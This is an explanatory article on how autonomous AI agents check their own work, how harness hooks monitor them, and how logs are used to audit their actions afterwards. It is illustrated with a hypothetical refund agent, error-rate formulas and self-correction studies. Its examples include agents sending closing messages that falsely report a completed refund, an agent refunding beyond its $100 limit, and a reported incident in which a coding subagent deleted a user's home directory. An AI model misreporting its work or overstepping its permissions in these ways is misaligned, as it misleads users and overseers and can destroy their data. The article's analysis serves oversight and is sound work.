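# Self-verification in autonomous AI agents, and the use of logs to check their actions afterwards

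## How an agent loop works and where checks and records enter it

An autonomous AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and other software carries them out. These actions can be almost anything a person does at a keyboard, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web, or changing records in a company's systems. A chatbot's user reads each reply before acting on it, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in a row, each depending on the result of the last, with nobody checking them as they happen. The agent therefore has to judge for itself whether its work is right and when to stop, and anyone who later wants to know what it did has to reconstruct its actions from records.

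AI agents all run on nearly the same simple cycle, which engineers call the agent loop. The model picks an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until something stops it. The loop goes back to *ReAct* (2022), which alternated a language model's written reasoning with actions such as Wikipedia lookups, so that the model could consider each result before its next step.

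The program that carries out the actions is the harness (some authors write "scaffold"). It is ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, supplies the text it reads, stores its files and records what happens. A language model on its own only produces text, so anyone who tests an agent is testing a model and a harness together, a point that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes explicitly. (Anthropic is the company that makes Claude.)

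### One pass through the loop

Suppose a customer of an online shop wants to cancel an order, and the shop asks an agent to cancel it and refund the $245 the customer paid. The agent has tools for looking up an order, cancelling it, issuing a refund and writing to the customer.

The harness first assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model will read: the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model produces either a final response or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the existing text, and sends the full history back to the model, which has no separate memory of earlier passes.

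In the refund case, the first tool call looks up the order, and the harness returns the result: paid, $245, not yet shipped. On the second pass, the model requests the cancellation, and the order system confirms it. On the third, it requests a refund of $245, and the payment service returns "accepted". On the fourth, the model ends the loop by writing to the customer instead of requesting a tool: "I have cancelled your order and refunded $245."

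### What stops the loop

That run ended because the model made no further tool call. When the model writes a message instead of requesting a tool, the harness hands control back to the user, and Bolin describes the work as complete "from the agent's perspective". The message could equally be a question for the user. This stopping rule includes no check that the refund arrived. Other harnesses follow the same rule. For example, the *Agent Loop* documentation for Strands Agents, another framework for building agents, lists a model with no further actions to take as the normal successful ending.

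Harnesses also let users limit a run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of limit in addition to the agent's own judgment: a maximum number of steps, a timeout and a cap on cost. Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example of an agent asked to fix failing software tests. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, which pass, and then reports the fix. This takes four passes through the loop, so a limit of two would have stopped the run before the edit. A cost cap is slightly less strict, because the harness checks spending only after each response arrives, so the last response can take spending over the cap.

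A limit stops the loop to protect the budget, whether or not the work is finished. With a limit of three passes, the refund agent would have stopped just after requesting the refund and before writing to anyone, so the money would have moved without the customer being told. Anthropic's harness labels each finished run as either a success or a run that ended in an error, such as hitting a limit. The harness has no access to the shop's payments database, so "success" can only mean that the loop ended without an error.

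The remaining option is to put a check at the exit. The evaluator, which decides whether to accept the work, may be the agent itself, a test program, another model or a person. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can install a script that runs every time the agent tries to finish. Alternatively, the user can write a goal in plain words, and a second model then reads the goal and the conversation so far and decides whether the goal is met, not yet met or impossible. If it is not yet met, the agent goes back to work with the second model's reason as guidance. A language model used as an evaluator is called a judge model. This one runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what the working agent has put into the conversation.

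People often combine a check with a limit. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), an agent works on a web page until the page scores at least 90 on Lighthouse, a tool for measuring page quality, or until the agent has tried five times.

### Transcript, environment state and closing message

The refund run leaves behind a transcript, an environment state and a closing message. The transcript contains the model's inputs, written reasoning, messages, tool calls and their results. The environment state is the actual condition of the files, databases and services that the agent acts on, regardless of what the agent says about them. The most important part of it here is the shop's payments database. The closing message is the only one of the three that most users ever see. It is also the last entry in the transcript, but it deserves separate treatment because it is the agent's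 summary of the rest.

Anthropic draws the same line with a flight-booking agent in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The agent may end by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the refund, there are at least five ways things could stand:

| What happened | Tool calls in the transcript | Payments database | Closing message |
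|---|---|---|---|
| All went well | One refund call, reply "accepted" | One refund of $245, paid | "Refunded $245" |
| The customer's bank rejected the refund an hour later | One refund call, reply "accepted" | One refund of $245, failed | "Refunded $245" |
| The agent never requested the refund | No refund call | No refund | "Refunded $245" |
| The first call timed out but went through, and the agent tried again | Two refund calls, one timeout, one "accepted" | Two refunds of $245, paid | "Refunded $245" |
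| A step limit cut the run short | One refund call, reply "accepted" | One refund of $245, paid | None |

The closing message is identical in the first four rows, but it is accurate in only one. The transcript is enough to catch the agent that never requested the refund. It also hints at the double refund, since a timeout followed by a second call is suspicious, but only the database shows whether the first call went through. Where the bank rejected the payment, the transcript matches that of the successful run line for line. The ground truth, which is whether the task was done as established by something other than the agent's own statement, is in the database. A false success is an agent's report of a completed task that the environment state contradicts.

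An agent's actions need checking as well as the final state of the database. Anthropic's guide includes an illustrative test for a customer-service agent handling a refund, and it checks the two separately. One part checks the state of the systems for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Another checks the tool calls for identity verification, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation to the customer. The $245 refund could pass the first part but would fail the second because the agent exceeded its authority. A skipped identity check would not show up in the payments table either. Kirgis and colleagues argue more generally that two runs can produce the same final output but differ in ways that matter a great deal for safety.

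Later readers get most of this material from the log, a time-ordered record of a run's events, written as they happen. The transcript is the part of the log that holds the model's inputs and outputs. The log can also include things the model never handled. For instance, Anthropic's harness writes an entry with session details at the start and one with token use and cost at the end. Kirgis and colleagues would also log what the evaluator received, the criteria it applied and what it decided.

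Some entries in the transcript are tool results recorded by the harness, and others are text generated by the model. The harness ran a tool and copied down the payment service's reply, "accepted". The model wrote "I have checked that the refund went through", and the surrounding tool calls have to support that claim. If no tool call queried the refund's status, the model did not check it.

### Three kinds of checking

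People use words like "verification", "monitoring" and "auditing" loosely for three activities that differ in who does the checking and when.

Self-verification is any check that an agent makes of its own work before it goes on or declares the task done. The test-fixing agent did this when it reran the tests after its edit. The refund agent would do it by querying the payments database before writing to the customer. Developers can write such checks into an agent's instructions. Anthropic's sample instructions for changes to a web page require the agent to open the page in a browser, click the new button, confirm that the right thing happens, and look for new errors. If any step fails, the agent must fix the problem and start again from the first step. Self-verification lets the agent correct mistakes while it is still working, but the same model does the work and the checking. An agent that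 misread the refund amount as $254 will look for a refund of $254, find it, and close the case without noticing the error.

Monitoring is checking done during the run by someone or something other than the agent. In Anthropic's harness, a developer can attach a hook, which is ordinary code that runs at a chosen point in the loop, such as just before a tool call. The shop could use a hook to block every refund above $200. The model would then receive a rejection instead of the tool's result, and would typically try another approach or report that it could not proceed. Monitoring can prevent harm, so it is attractive for actions that are hard to undo. But a monitor has to allow or block an action before the outcome is known, so it can't take into account that the customer's bank will reject a refund an hour later.

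In post-hoc checking, someone uses records after the run to establish what the agent did and whether it was correct and permitted. For example, an accountant at the shop might compare last week's agent logs with the payments database. The accountant can no longer stop the second refund, though the shop may be able to recover the money. But the accountant can see the whole run at once, take as long as the case needs, and use information that nobody had during the run, including what the bank did.

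Self-checks, live monitoring and later investigation can share the same records. When the refund agent queries the database before closing, the query and its result go into the transcript, where the accountant can find them. A monitor reading a log live is usually reading the same log that an investigator reads a month later. Claude Code's judge model falls somewhere between self-checking and live monitoring, because it is separate from the model doing the work but relies entirely on what that model has shown it.

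### Runs that last for days

The refund takes four passes and perhaps a minute, but many agents now run for far longer. According to Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model can work on loosely specified engineering tasks for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a job. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) describe one deployment that ran for six weeks and 61 cycles of work.

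Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can handle at once. Before a long run fills it, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process. If the shop's $100 limit appeared only in an early message, the agent might later be working without it, and an investigator would need the full log to notice. Long jobs also stretch over several sessions, each starting with a fresh context. Park and Choi recommend that one session hand over to the next through files. Anthropic's engineers did something similar in a system that built whole applications over several hours. Such files often hold structured state, which means task records in a fixed, machine-readable form, such as a list of requirements marked passed or not passed.

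The closing message poses the same problem when an agent uses subagents. In Anthropic's harness, a subagent returns only its final response to the agent that started it. This keeps the main agent's context small, but the main agent, much like the shop's customer, has only a report that the work is done. It has to check the environment state itself to find out more.

People still intervene in agents' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the preceding six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. But by mid-August 2026, the company's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At that ratio, its researchers could not have followed every step even if they had done nothing else.

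## The argument that autonomy depends on self-verification

When nobody reads each step, something else has to catch the mistakes, and the usual candidate is the agent itself. Spelled out, the argument for this has five premises:

1. Every step can fail.
2. An uncorrected error carries into later steps.
3. No person reads every step.
4. The decision to stop is itself a judgement that the work is right.
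5. Checking work is often easier than doing it.

If steps can fail and errors carry forward, a long run will probably go wrong unless something corrects it along the way. People can't correct it if they aren't reading the agent's work during the run. The agent already has to judge its own work to decide when to stop, and if checking work is easier than doing it, that judgement may be useful even when the agent's first attempt was wrong.

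All five premises are roughly true, but they support a slightly different conclusion from the usual one. Long runs need frequent checks, but the premises don't establish who or what should make them. A mediocre check can also do more harm than no check.

### How errors compound

Suppose that a job takes 100 steps, that the agent gets each step wrong with probability e = 0.01, and that a single wrong step ruins the job. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so a mistake on one doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. The chance of completing n steps without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. For 100 steps this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so the same agent completes only about 13% of 200-step jobs. To complete 90% of 100-step jobs, it would have to reduce its error rate to about one step in a thousand.

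A single error can be fatal to a task. Suppose the shop's refund agent looks up the wrong order in its first step. It then cancels that order, refunds the customer and writes to them, and each step is a reasonable response to the one before. The mistaken lookup stays in the agent's context on every later pass, where it looks like an established fact.

Many errors are less serious. An agent that opens the wrong file only wastes a step, and one that misspells a file name gets an error message and tries again. So e should count only the errors that do damage and that the agent wouldn't have fixed in the normal course of its work. For a capable agent, e may be far lower than the overall error rate. This changes the numbers more than it changes the argument, because an agent that reads an error message and tries again is already checking its own work.

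The assumption that errors are independent is more doubtful. Real errors cluster, since an agent that has misunderstood a job will get many of its steps wrong. Suppose an agent errs on 0.1% of steps in half of its jobs and on 1.9% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it now completes about 90% of the first group and 15% of the second, or 53% overall. Clustering raises the success rate for a given average error rate because further errors in a run that has already failed don't change the outcome. The 37% figure therefore illustrates how errors compound, and is probably pessimistic. A real forecast would need measurements of how a particular agent's success rate falls with length on a particular kind of job.

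### Reviewing only the result

Someone who doesn't read every step can still review the final result. The shop's customer needs only a bank statement to see whether the $245 arrived. If runs take few resources, the reviewer never makes a mistake, and failed attempts have no lasting effects, the simplest plan is to rerun the job until a result passes. For a 100-step job with a 1% error rate per step, this takes 2.7 attempts on average, which is tolerable.

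The plan scales badly. A 300-step job needs about 20 attempts, or 6,100 steps in all, and a 500-step job needs about 150 attempts. If a checker instead reviews the work after every ten steps and sends the agent back to redo only those ten when they contain an error, the 300-step job takes about 332 steps. This checker has the same perfect judgement as the final reviewer, so the whole saving comes from catching errors early.

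People often do something between reading everything an agent did and reading only the result. OpenAI's researchers, for example, step in partway through long tasks. Some of an agent's apparent reliability on such tasks depends on a person being available to step in.

The calculation doesn't require the agent to check its own work. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, Meiklejohn (2026) distinguishes self-verification from a separate verifier, which is a different agent or system, and from a structural gate, which blocks the work until it passes. A test suite that blocks faulty code changes could make the ten-step check as well as an agent could, and probably better. Self-verification is attractive mostly because it is fast and doesn't require coordinating a second system. Its drawback is that the agent is, in Meiklejohn's words, "blind to its own mistakes".

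Even with a separate verifier, an agent usually makes some judgement of its own work when it decides to stop. Requiring it to pass a test first takes that decision away from it, but only works if someone can define passing in advance. Meiklejohn cites data from MAST, an analysis of failures in multi-agent systems, in which 23.5% of the failures across seven frameworks involved stopping too early or checking incompletely or incorrectly. This is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents misjudge when to stop, but it is large for a problem that, by Meiklejohn's account, most papers on such systems mention only in a subsection.

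### When a check helps

A check can miss errors, and it can also raise false alarms about work that was fine. Let it catch a share d of the errors, and let the agent repair a share r of those caught. Let it also flag a share f of the good steps, and let the agent break a share b of those while trying to fix them. The new error rate per step is:

e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)fb

Here e(1 − dr) is the errors that survive the check, and (1 − e)fb is the errors that the check creates.

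Suppose 10 of 1,000 steps are bad. With d = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the check catches six of the bad steps and the agent repairs three, leaving seven if there are no false alarms. But with f = 0.1, the check also flags 99 good steps, and with b = 0.1, the agent breaks about ten of them. That brings the total to about 17 bad steps, more than the original 10.

| Check on an agent that gets 1% of steps wrong | Bad steps per 1,000 | Success over 100 steps |
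|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 | 37% |
| Catches 60% of errors, repairs half of those, no false alarms | 7 | 50% |
| Same detection and repair, but flags 10% of good steps and breaks a tenth of those | 17 | 18% |

A false alarm rate of 10% with one botched repair in ten doesn't sound terrible. It does so much damage because the good steps outnumber the bad ones by 99 to 1, which gives the agent far more chances to break something than to fix something. A check lowers the error rate only if:

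dr / fb > (1 − e) / e

At e = 0.01, the right-hand side is 99, so the check must be at least 99 times as likely to repair a bad step as to break a good one. The check in the last row of the table is only 30 times as likely (0.3 against 0.01).

The same check would help a worse agent, one that gets more than about 3.2% of its steps wrong. For an agent with a 5% error rate, it would raise success over 20 steps from about 36% to 40%. The same check can therefore become harmful as the agent improves. A developer who added a self-review instruction for last year's model has a reason to test whether it still helps this year's.

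One way to make checking safer is to lower f by using checks that rarely fail on good work, such as well-written tests. Another is to lower b by having the agent look again after an alarm. If it then leaves sound work alone, a false alarm uses time and money but adds no errors.

The formula has its own independence assumption, which is that the check catches every kind of error at the same rate, whatever caused it. Two checks that each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were unrelated. If the second misses exactly what the first missed, they still catch only 60%. An agent's own checks are vulnerable to this because whatever led it to make the mistake is often still there when it looks for the mistake. (How large d, r, f and b are for real agents is a question for measurement.)

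### Whether checking is easier than doing

For many jobs, checking the work is clearly easier than doing it. Solving a hard sudoku may take an hour, while checking a completed grid takes a minute. An agent may need to read thousands of lines of code to fix a bug, but it can run the tests in seconds if somebody has written them. The refund agent can check the status of its refund with one query.

For other jobs, the advantage is small or absent. If an agent reports that no earlier court case deals with some question, the only way to be sure is to repeat the search. Checking a summary of a 300-page contract for omissions requires reading the contract. Park and Choi stress that for open-ended goals, such as attracting more users, the evidence of success may not exist inside the run.

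Checking that something is present is usually easier than checking that nothing is missing or broken. Most agent jobs involve both. After a code change, for example, an agent can easily confirm that a new button works, but confirming that nothing else stopped working is much harder. An agent that does only the easier check can honestly pass its own check and still leave a fault behind.

An agent may also choose a weak check when a strong one is available, for instance by rereading its code instead of running it. Meiklejohn argues that checks work better with a "modality shift", in which the agent examines its work in a different form from the one it produced. The example is Cursor, a commercial coding tool. When its agent changes a user interface, it writes the code, starts the app, takes a screenshot and checks whether the картина matches the intention. Meiklejohn ranks this kind of self-check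 level with a separate verifier that reads only text, and above an agent rereading its own text.

This seems right as a ranking, but Meiklejohn goes too far in claiming that the agent "can't make the same mistake twice" because it is looking at a different representation of the work. Suppose the user wanted a cancel button on the orders page and the agent understood this as the account page. The screenshot will show the button on the account page, and the agent will approve it. Checking the work in a different form exposes slips in execution, such as a missing button, but does little to catch a misread request, because the agent compares the screenshot with the same misreading. To catch that, the check has to go back to the user's original words, or to someone who hasn't already interpreted them.

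### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two methods from 2023 put into practice the idea that a model can criticise its own output. In *Self-Refine* (2023), a single model produces an answer, gives feedback on it, and revises it in light of the feedback, using a separate prompt for each step. The model repeats the feedback and revision until a stopping condition is met, which can be a fixed number of rounds or a sign that the quality has stopped changing, according to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). In one of the *Self-Refine* examples, a user mentions an interest in table tennis and the model's first reply contains nothing about the game. The feedback points this out, and the revised reply is more engaging. The method requires no additional training, so anyone with access to a model can use it.

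The error formula applies to each round of such a loop. If d, r, f and b stay the same from round to round, the error rate approaches fb / (dr + fb), whatever its starting value. For the bad check in the table, this is about 3.2%, the same as the break-even point. Work that starts with 10% of its parts wrong improves with each round, but work that starts at 1% gets worse, reaching 1.7% after one round, 2.2% after two and 2.5% after three. Extra rounds can't push the rate below 3.2%, though a better check could. Quality stops changing when repairs and damage balance, so stable quality is weak evidence that the answer is right. Park and Choi cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which self-correction without outside feedback failed to improve models' reasoning and sometimes made it worse. A check below the break-even point would produce that pattern.

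In *Reflexion* (2023), an agent learns from whole attempts at a task. After each attempt, the environment returns a signal, which may be as simple as success or failure. The model uses this signal to write a summary of what to learn, which is added to its context for the next attempt. On AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the method beat strong baselines by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds of learning. The paper also reports improvements of 20% on HotPotQA, where questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and up to 11% on HumanEval's Python problems.

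Park and Choi treat both methods as resting on the premise that a model can reliably judge its own output. This describes Self-Refine well but Reflexion less well, because a Reflexion agent can learn from the environment that it failed and then only has to work out why. Reflexion's results are good evidence that models can use an outside signal, but much weaker evidence that they can do without one.

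Developers are still building on Reflexion. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a ReAct agent that uses it. An evaluator scores every action, and a score of zero leads the model to write a new plan. The agent keeps the three most recent plans in memory. This process depends on accurate scores, because the model won't write a new plan if the evaluator wrongly gives an action full marks.

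Reflexion also needs a task that the agent can attempt again. A simulated kitchen resets between attempts, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Many tools that people now give to agents act on things that cannot be reset.

### Actions that nobody can undo

In the error formula, r is the share of caught errors that the agent repairs. For an email sent to the wrong person, or a deleted file with no backup, r is zero. Checking afterwards then leaves the error rate unchanged, even if the check catches every error. For such actions, a check helps only if it comes before the action.

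In one example from July 2026, recorded as *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database, the AI investor Matt Shumer reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in a Mac's home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. The model was doing a cleanup task in a high-autonomy mode of Codex. A subagent assigned to review reportedly used the wrong value for `$HOME`, the variable that holds the directory's location, and ran `rm -rf` on the whole directory. That command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Shumer stopped the process, but much of the damage was already done.

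OpenAI confirmed that such deletions had occurred. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team and had looked into a handful of reports. Sottiaux said that in the most common case, the model tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary directory and then deleted `$HOME` itself by "an honest mistake". This happened mostly when users had given Codex full access to the machine, with no sandbox (a restricted area that the agent can't act outside) and with automatic review switched off. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* adds that this review exists to detect and block such risky actions.

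Checking would have been much easier than doing the task here. Before deleting anything, the agent could have printed the location and seen that it was the user's entire home directory. Listing the remaining files afterwards would have exposed the mistake just as reliably, but too late to prevent the deletion. The subagent that reportedly ran the command was a reviewer. A reviewer that can run any command can do as much damage as the agent it reviews, so it makes sense to let reviewers read files but not delete them.

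OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published two weeks before the incident, describes a test of whether the model can finish tasks without overwriting a user's data. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions for this but relied on training for GPT-5.6. Sol scored slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on avoiding overwrites and matched it on a measure that combined avoidance with finishing the task. These scores are useful for comparing models, but an average is little guide to the worst case, because a run that fails harmlessly and a run that wipes a disk each count as one failure.

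The agent can also ask the user before it does anything risky, and OpenAI trains the model to follow a confirmation policy for high-risk actions. False alarms are a problem here too, because a user who has approved dozens of harmless deletions may well approve the next one without reading it. In the example of 1,000 steps, the check with false alarms flagged six bad steps and 99 good ones.

OpenAI responded to the deletions by steering users towards safer permission settings and adding safeguards. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a later model, OpenAI says it is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. But with enough agents running, even very rare deletions will affect some users. A backup that the agent can't reach protects against deletions that every check misses, because it makes r greater than zero again.

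## How far an agent's check of its own work can be trusted

Whether a self-check helps depends on how many errors it catches, how many of those the agent repairs, and how much correct work the agent damages after false alarms. In a September 2026 study, ten agents nearly always checked their work, but the checks exposed only 61% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired about half of those. When the checks found no errors, the solution was correct only about half the time.

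Most of these agents' first solutions were wrong, so that finding is less damning than it sounds. How far a check can be trusted also depends on its type.

### Rereading and testing

An agent can check its work by rereading its text or code and judging whether it looks right, or by testing it, which means running something and reading the result. The shop's refund agent is rereading when it looks over its message to the customer and decides that the amount is correct, and testing when it queries the payments database.

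A model that rereads its work gains no new facts, so it can only find mistakes it could have noticed the first time. The case for rereading rests on the hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, which *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces through the research on self-correction. A test can provide outside evidence that the model is wrong. But the model usually chooses the test and always has to interpret the result, so testing still relies on the model's judgement.

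### Early experiments with rereading

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported the failure of self-correction that Park and Choi cite. They gave models tasks such as school mathematics problems and common-sense questions, then had the models correct their answers in two rounds without outside feedback, which they call intrinsic self-correction. They counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

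Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, thought such tasks were too easy to be informative. On a multiple-choice question, for example, a model that hears its answer is wrong can just pick another. They chose puzzles with many possible answers that a simple program can check:

- In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
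- In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match.
- In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with the familiar words disguised.

GPT-4 proposed an answer, then checked it in response to a separate prompt. If GPT-4 judged the answer wrong, its criticism was included in the next attempt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4 as the checker with a program that never misjudges an answer (a sound checker). Finally, they removed the criticism and repeated the original question until the sound checker accepted an answer.

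| Task (100 problems each) | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker says "right" or "wrong" | Up to 15 fresh answers, sound checker picks | Correct answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 97% |

The last column, from a separate test of GPT-4 as a checker, explains most of the damage. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, so it kept discarding good colourings and replacing them with worse ones. Its overall accuracy as a checker was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

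Checking a graph colouring is very easy, since it only requires looking at each connection in turn. But a particular model may not be better at checking answers than at finding them, even when the problem itself is easier to check than to solve. Blocksworld was the only task where GPT-4 rejected few correct answers, and also the only one where checking its own answers helped.

The sound checker's advantage came largely from letting the model guess many times and reliably choosing among the guesses. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little. This holds for three of their tasks, but in Blocksworld, feedback that named the first mistaken step raised accuracy from 60% to 87%.

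GPT-4 is now an old model. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question more recently, testing eight open models on mathematics, science and common-sense problems. The model writes its reasoning one step at a time. If the answer is wrong, the model names the first bad step, and the program has it continue from just before that step.

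When an outside checker told the models which answers were wrong, it produced a "self-correction lift" of 15–31%. Once the models knew there was a mistake, they could often find it. Restarting from before the first error was 2.7 times as likely to lead to a correct answer as restarting from after it.

Without the outside checker, the models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and left 74.9% of right ones alone. Overall, the method corrected 10.8% of the answers that were initially wrong and broke 3.9% of those that were initially right. At those rates, the method improves accuracy only if more than about 27% of first answers are wrong, so a model that was right 80% of the time would become less accurate.

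The models also got worse at recognising correct answers as the rounds went on. Some of this decline occurs because answers that a model readily accepts leave the loop early, while those that are harder to judge stay in. The decline is still a reason to limit the number of rounds. Samanta and colleagues still regard verification as the bottleneck for models that correct themselves without help.

### Why the work and the test can share a mistake

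An agent that can run programs can write a test for its work instead of relying on rereading. A failed test gives the agent real information, but the test is less trustworthy because the same agent wrote the work.

An agent's check of its own work can fail because the agent misread the task. The refund agent, for example, misread the amount as $254 and then checked for a refund of $254.

The other way is through omission. Suppose an agent writes code to sort customers by surname and doesn't think of customers who have only one name. It won't test for them either. Here the agent has understood the task, and every test it wrote may be correct, but none of them covers the case that breaks the code.

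*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports how often tests written by a model let bad fixes through in an experiment with 449 software repair tasks. Of the initial fixes that passed the generated tests, 50 of 229 (22%) by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 (33%) by GPT-4o failed tests that the models hadn't seen. These are older models, and the counts don't separate misreadings from omissions. In another version of the experiment, the models could see correct tests for the bug during the repair, and some fixes passed those tests but still broke something else.

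An agent can also write tests that are too shallow. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote a large program for building other software, along with its tests. All the tests passed, but at first the program could build little more than a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed missing features that took about another week of work. Some tests checked only that a command ran, not whether it did the right thing.

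When agents check other people's solutions, they make the opposite error and reject valid work. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs to judge solutions to 222 agent tasks. A good judging program has to accept every valid solution, including ones its author wouldn't have produced. The programs rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones.

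In one case, GPT-6 Astra wrote a judging program for a banking task in which an agent submits a card application and records why a customer wants to close an account. The program had a list of permitted tools, and GPT-6 Astra had left out a harmless query that looks up the customer's past disputes. The program rejected all nine valid test solutions, all of which used the query. GPT-6 Astra had tried out the program beforehand, but on a solution that didn't use the query. It also ran out of trial runs before the program had accepted a complete valid solution.

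These false rejections and the false passes on an agent's own work plausibly have the same cause. A test reflects its author's assumptions about the task. The author's own solution passes because it fits those assumptions, even when they are wrong, while someone else's valid solution may fail because it doesn't fit them. If so, a strict test isn't necessarily a good one. Yin and colleagues suggest testing the judging program on both a correct solution and permitted variations of it.

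### Ten agents at the command line

Knowing whether an agent finished a task correctly isn't enough to judge how reliable its checks are, because an agent that succeeded may have got the task right the first time or caught and fixed an error. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish these cases.

In the study, ten models each ran three times on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Each task has an official grader, a program that checks whether the computer's final state is correct. All ten models used the same harness, Terminus-2, whose basic instructions don't tell the agent to check its work.

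Three judge models then read each transcript and marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution. They also recorded whether the agent then checked that solution and what the first round of checks showed. To find out whether the solution was correct, the researchers replayed the agent's recorded commands up to the marked point on a fresh copy of the computer and ran the official grader on the result.

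Self-checking worked well in one of the runs. GLM-5.2 had to prove in Coq, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, that *n* + *m* equals *m* + *n*. It wrote a full proof and ran the Coq compiler, which reported an error on line 13. The model worked out that it had applied one of its assumptions in the wrong direction, rewrote that part, and compiled the proof successfully. The grader failed the first version and passed the last.

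Across all ten models, the averages were:

| What Luo and colleagues measured | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checked its first complete solution | 99.53% | 98–100% |
| Checks exposed an error, when the solution was wrong | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| Agent ended with a correct solution, when checks had exposed a real error | 49.36% | 24–76% |
| Checks passed the solution, when it was right | 90.25% | 87–93% |
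| Solution was wrong, when checks reported an error | 92.65% | 85–99% |
| Solution was right, when checks passed it | 51.52% | 30–67% |

Agents readily check their work, but their checks miss nearly four in ten wrong solutions, and half of the errors they do expose are still uncorrected at the end.

Even so, continuing to work after the first complete solution improved results considerably. On average, 31.93% of first solutions were right, compared with 57.34% of final ones, a gain of 25.4 percentage points. Every model gained at least 14.6 points.

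The break-even formula for self-checks helps explain this. The agents had about a 30% chance (0.6143 × 0.4936) of repairing a wrong solution. Their chance of breaking a correct one was at most about 10%, since 90.25% of correct solutions passed the checks. Even if the agents had broken every correct solution that failed a check, checking would have increased the share of correct solutions as long as more than about a quarter of first solutions were wrong, and about two thirds were.

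Stronger models weren't better at catching their own errors. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 49.60% of its wrong solutions, while the small Qwen3.5-9B's checks exposed 69.75%. But GPT-5.5 repaired 75.46% of the exposed errors, and Qwen3.5-9B only 23.65%. This is probably because weak models often make crude mistakes, such as writing a program that crashes, while strong models avoid most of those and are left with errors that are harder to see. Across the ten models, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between repair rate and final accuracy, although a model that is good at solving tasks would be expected to be good at repairs too.

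### What a pass is worth

Only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct. That figure depends on how many solutions were correct before checking as well as on the quality of the checks, so it doesn't by itself show that the checks are no better than a coin toss.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 first solutions and 300 of them are right. If its checks pass 90.25% of right solutions, 271 of the 300 pass. If they catch 61.43% of wrong ones, they miss 38.57%, so 270 of the 700 wrong solutions pass too. Of the 541 passes, 271 are right, or 50%. With *p* as the share of first solutions that are right, Bayes' rule gives:

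P(right, given a pass) = 0.9025*p* / (0.9025*p* + 0.3857(1 − *p*))

The same reasoning gives the chance that a solution is wrong when the checks report an error. (This treats the few checks with no usable result as if they had reported the wrong thing, which barely affects the numbers.)

| First solutions that are right | Right, given a pass | Wrong, given an error report |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 94% |
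| 70% | 85% | 73% |
| 90% | 95% | 41% |

In every row, a pass multiplies the odds that the solution is right by about 2.3. At the study's actual starting point of 31.93%, the formula gives 52%, close to the measured 51.52%. Solutions that pass are right only about half the time mostly because the tasks are hard. On easy tasks, solutions that passed the same checks would be right 95% of the time, but mostly because the agent would usually be right anyway.

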